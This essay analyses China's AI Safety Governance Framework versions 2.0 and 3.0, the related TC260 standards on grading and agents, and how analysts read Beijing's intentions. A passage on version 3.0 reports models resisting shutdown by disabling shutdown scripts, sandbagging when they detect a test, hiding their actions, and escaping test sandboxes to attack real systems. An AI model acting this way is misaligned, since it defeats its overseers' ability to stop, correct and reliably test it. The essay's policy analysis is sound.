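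The draft application security guide of January 2026 has the most direct link to version 2.0. In it, TC260 refers readers to version 2.0 by name for identifying risks and uses the framework's definitions of agents, adversarial attacks and data poisoning. The guide belongs to a series of practice guidelines, which rank below national standards. Its drafters included CNCERT/CC, two large state banks, technology companies, and data or information centres under the health, education and emergency management ministries. TC260 plans further guides for particular sectors, which fits the framework's call for sector regulators to adapt the grading scheme.

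The guide also uses the five risk levels to determine which companies may work on an application. An organisation first grades the planned application, then rates the security capability of every company that will build or run it. Each company's rating must be at least as high as the application's risk level, and a company that falls short must improve or be replaced. The choice of formula could therefore decide whether a small software firm may run the homework chatbot in the example above. The firm would need a rating of 3 if the scores are averaged, but a 5 if the highest score counts.

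After launch, the organisation repeats its security tests every year. It also has to test again if the system's use, intelligence or scale changes markedly. If the safeguards no longer work, it returns to the planning stage. A chatbot that spread from one school across a province would need new tests even if its code had not changed.

In July 2026, China's standards administration added a mandatory standard on the security of agent applications to the national plan. According to the Xinjiang Administration for Market Regulation's *《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准制修订计划汇总表*, a list of planned mandatory standards, the CAC is in charge and has assigned the work to TC260, with the telephone company China Mobile among the drafters. The project has 18 months, so it would be due around the start of 2028. A Chinese industry weekly, 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), calls it the world's first mandatory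 national standard on agent security.

None of these accounts links the agent standard to version 2.0. Some influence is likely, because the same institutions are responsible for both and Gao Lin had cited agents as a reason for the update. But TC260 also had more recent reasons to act, such as the official warnings about the OpenClaw agent in early 2026. It had issued other advice on agents that summer, including the guidelines for organisations that deploy or use them described in Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines for deployment*. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* describes another draft, on how agents interact with each other and with external tools, and connects it to the mandatory standard but not to the framework.

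## How did outside China-watchers read it, and were they right?

Most outside analysts expected version 2.0 to lead to new standards, and the 2026 drafts have largely proved them right. They agreed less about whom TC260 was writing for and whether the framework's passages on weapons and loss of control meant that Beijing had made those risks a priority.

### An audience at home or abroad

For Sheehan and Singer, how to read the framework depends a lot on its intended audience. If TC260 wrote mainly for foreigners, the framework is part of China's AI diplomacy, and its warnings may be there to make a good impression. If it wrote for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, the warnings are more likely to reflect what officials think and what they will regulate next.

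Outside China-watchers found some signs that the framework was aimed at foreign readers. The drafters wrote that version 1.0 served to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and to build consensus among governments. TC260 published both versions in Chinese and English, and a few passages call for international cooperation, such as sharing information about new AI threats.

But Sheehan and Singer thought the evidence for a domestic audience was stronger. Version 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards. China released Version 2.0 during Cybersecurity Week, "a thoroughly domestic event", although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. At the UN, China instead presented its AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, a rather vague invitation to copy its plan for spreading AI through the economy. They concluded that the framework is mainly a roadmap for the Chinese bureaucracy.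 Abroad, it lets China lead by example, but it is not a step toward any particular agreement.

The venue is the weaker part of this argument. More than thirty foreign standards experts were in Kunming that week for TC260's meetings, and the committee has released every version of the framework at Cybersecurity Week, so it may have chosen the venue out of habit. The standards are better evidence, because a text written only to impress foreigners would not need a plan for carrying it out.

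Geopolitechs saw the framework moving "from a domestic focus to an international presence". Version 1.0 encouraged countries to cooperate and share good practice, while version 2.0 calls for global rules through the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS. In the official announcement, a CNCERT/CC official also hoped the framework would advance cooperation under multilateral mechanisms. But naming more forums is a small change, since international cooperation was already one of the four principles of version 1.0.

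The newsletter also predicted that the CAC would concentrate on its domestic rules, while a new World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in July 2025, would represent China and its allies abroad. This division of labour fits the Carnegie reading well.

### Standards, and influence without new laws

Geopolitechs had also argued that the yearly updates let the CAC keep its influence without new binding law. Scholars were still debating AI governance intensely, but Geopolitechs found little sign that they were affecting policy.

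This description was accurate for about seven months. In October 2025 China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but according to AI Safety in China, the article created no new duties for developers. In April 2026 the government finalised a regulation on human-like AI. Sheehan said in *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 ChinaTalk podcast, that the regulation addressed addiction, effects on minors and psychosis related to AI use. Version 2.0 had warned about emotional dependence on such products in September 2025. This does not show that the framework caused the regulation, but its derivative risks were a good forecast of what the government would regulate.

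In May 2026, the CAC and two other agencies also issued a policy on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as China's first systematic treatment of agents as a distinct subject of governance. By then, the yearly framework was one of several ways the regulator was shaping the field.

SESEC made a narrower forecast, that risk grading would produce a wave of new national and sector standards. The draft grading standard followed in July 2026, but much of the other activity has been about agents. TC260's work plan for 2026 lists agent safety among six priorities for AI safety standards. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a later report proposed eight standards on agents, six of them for the next one or two years. Interest in agents such as OpenClaw probably explains this work better than the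 grading scheme does. SESEC was right that many standards were coming, but grading was only one of the reasons.

### Human survival in the Chinese commentaries

Wang Yingchun, in the commentary on the CAC's website from which Jiang quotes, argues that version 2.0 goes beyond familiar subjects such as harmful content to cover social structures, scientific activity and the survival of humanity. He writes that its aim is to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term future.

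Hong Yanqing made a similar argument in the commentary that both Jiang and the Carnegie analysts quote. Hong wrote that the new principle must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. He also presented the framework as "a China solution" to global AI governance, which suggests he also had foreign readers in mind. Sheehan and Singer value such commentaries as a guide to how influential scholars understand a document, but caution that officials may implement it differently.

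Neither man was a detached observer. A regulator is unlikely to publish criticism of its own project on its website. Sheehan also counts the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where Wang works, among the Chinese organisations most concerned about AI safety, so Wang may have stressed the parts of the text that his colleagues most wanted officials to act on. Still, the CAC was willing to publish a commentary with this emphasis.

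Concordia AI is harder to classify as an outside observer. It is based in Beijing and calls itself a social enterprise (Ng, 2024, *AI Policy in China*), but it writes in English for readers abroad. It also has a stake in the subject because it worked with the Shanghai laboratory on a framework for managing risks from the most capable models.

Concordia AI and Sheehan disagree about how much had changed. In 2024, Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, found "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks" in version 1.0, whereas Sheehan told ChinaTalk that it was "very light" on AI safety in the American sense. Version 1.0 listed 26 risks, with one entry each for weapons and loss of control, so "substantial" is generous.

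### Does naming extreme risks make them a priority?

In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, October 2025), Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest concluded that the safety of the most advanced AI was "a secondary priority" in China, behind AI development and economic growth.

Their article is about CnAISDA, not the framework. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions that serves as the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It had eminent leaders but no dedicated staff, budget of its own or Chinese-language website. The three analysts also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments of the 2024 Seoul AI summit had fulfilled them, though they described compliance as patchy elsewhere too.

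Singer also co-wrote the more hopeful Carnegie article, which came out two days later, and the two are compatible. Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote that more domestic work by CnAISDA would be stronger evidence of the leadership's concern than its activity abroad. By that standard, version 2.0 is some evidence of concern, because its main audience was domestic. But describing a risk is a much smaller step than testing models for it. Sheehan and Singer, who were also cautious about content control, wrote that China still gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

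Sheehan had also asked people involved in version 2.0 what its passages on misuse and loss of control meant for policy. He recalled on ChinaTalk that in September 2025 they told him safety was on the agenda, but that they did not yet know what they thought about it. This account is second-hand and its sources are unnamed, but it is still useful evidence because people who wanted to impress an American analyst would probably have claimed more.

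Another Chinese institution ranked the risks explicitly. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published a 58-page report on AI safety on 24 November 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT proposed setting priorities by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave these examples:

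| Risk | CAICT's reasons | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harms that current systems already cause | High severity and likelihood | High |
| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Lower severity, high likelihood, mature technology | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control in future general AI | Very high severity, low near-term likelihood, immature technology | Medium to low |

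The ranking is good evidence against treating every risk in the framework as urgent. It doesn't settle what the framework's drafters thought, since CAICT answers to a different ministry. The ranking also depends on a forecast, and CAICT's method would give loss of control a higher priority if it came to look likely in the near term. CAICT recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for that risk.

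CAICT had focused its practical work on cybersecurity. It tested 15 open-source coding models and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. In one part of the tests, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had spoken publicly about the importance of these risks.

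On ChinaTalk, Sheehan suggested that China doubts such weapons risks because its government feels less threatened by foreign terrorists than the American government does, though he called this explanation "half-baked". Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China policy, disagreed. He described the Communist Party as obsessed with worst cases, and attributed its relative lack of concern to assumptions about how AI differs from existing capabilities. Both men assumed the concern was lower, even though version 2.0 had discussed these weapons in detail.

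Eight months after the Kunming release, the passages on extreme risks had changed little about what companies had to do. Sheehan said that Chinese developers tested for the gravest risks far less than American ones did, partly because they already had to pass so many compulsory checks. In May 2026, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* found that Chinese experts and companies were still mainly occupied with chip restrictions, model registration, content compliance and copyright.

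### Version 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called the framework a benchmark that regulators may follow, although it is not mandatory, in an interview for China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps most of version 2.0's structure, including three categories of risk, risk grading, advice for four stages of a system's life and an appendix on trustworthy AI. It also keeps the principle of preventing loss of control.

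The clearest addition is an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, which takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, against about two for the appendix on trustworthy AI. Agents also come first among the application risks, where version 1.0 had put content safety, followed by robots and other AI systems with a physical body. The entries on agents cover stolen credentials, misunderstood or hijacked goals, poisoned tools and corrupted memory. The order of a list is not a ranking, but the change is large, and the Carnegie article on version 2.0 had not discussed agents.

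The treatment of loss of control changed even more. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 warned about what a future AI might do. Version 3.0 also describes what existing models have reportedly done, and lists this behaviour among the inherent risks. Some models refused a user's order to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script so they could finish their task. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores.

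TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety tests less reliable. Version 2.0 advises developers to test regularly for loss of control. The unreliability of tests affects that advice, because a good result means little if the model behaves differently after the test.

This is stronger evidence of official concern than anything in version 2.0, and by then the subject also had President Xi Jinping's support. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), an American research institute's collection of Chinese statements, excerpts a July 2026 speech in which Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control". He wanted laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. TC260 lists the same four in its principle on human control. But it still calls innovation and development the "first priority"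 in the opening paragraph of the principles, much as the sceptics would have expected.

Version 3.0 also has a section on regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try new products under supervision with some tolerance for mistakes. This fits Geopolitechs' picture of a regulator that prefers to guide companies without strict new laws. Two officials from the bodies that worked on version 3.0 discussed it in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of the state radio broadcaster CNR. Li Yangchun said that sandboxes leave room to make and correct errors. Wang Zhiwei said that China still needed regular professional tests to find poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to check the strength of guardrails. Wang's remarks suggest that part of Sheehan and Singer's criticism of Chinese safety testing still held a year later.

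The drafting bodies changed again for version 3.0. The official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), credits TC260 with organising the work and names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre among the participants. It does not name CNCERT/CC, which organised version 2.0, though the list of participants is open-ended. The CAC guided the work on both versions, so Geopolitechs was right to look to the CAC, more than to the drafting bodies, to explain the series.

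TC260 now wants to make full use of the World AI Cooperation Organization, as Geopolitechs had expected of China in 2025. Li Yangchun also stressed helping developing countries build their AI capacity. The series therefore now has a clearer diplomatic purpose, but it is still released each year at a domestic event.

Concordia AI also placed version 3.0 in a diplomatic setting. Gabriel Wagner's 23 September 2026 issue of its *AI Safety in China* is headlined "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump". The release date is poor evidence that Beijing timed the framework for the summit, because all three versions came out in the second or third week of September.

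The Foreign Ministry was less conciliatory than the framework. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) reports that on the day of the release, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun rebuked an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic. Amodei had warned of grave risks from AI, but he had also described its development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes, which gave Beijing a separate reason to object. The ministry dismissed the idea of a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms (*Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, The News International, 2026).

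In Washington later that month, Xi said AI must remain under human control. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow development.
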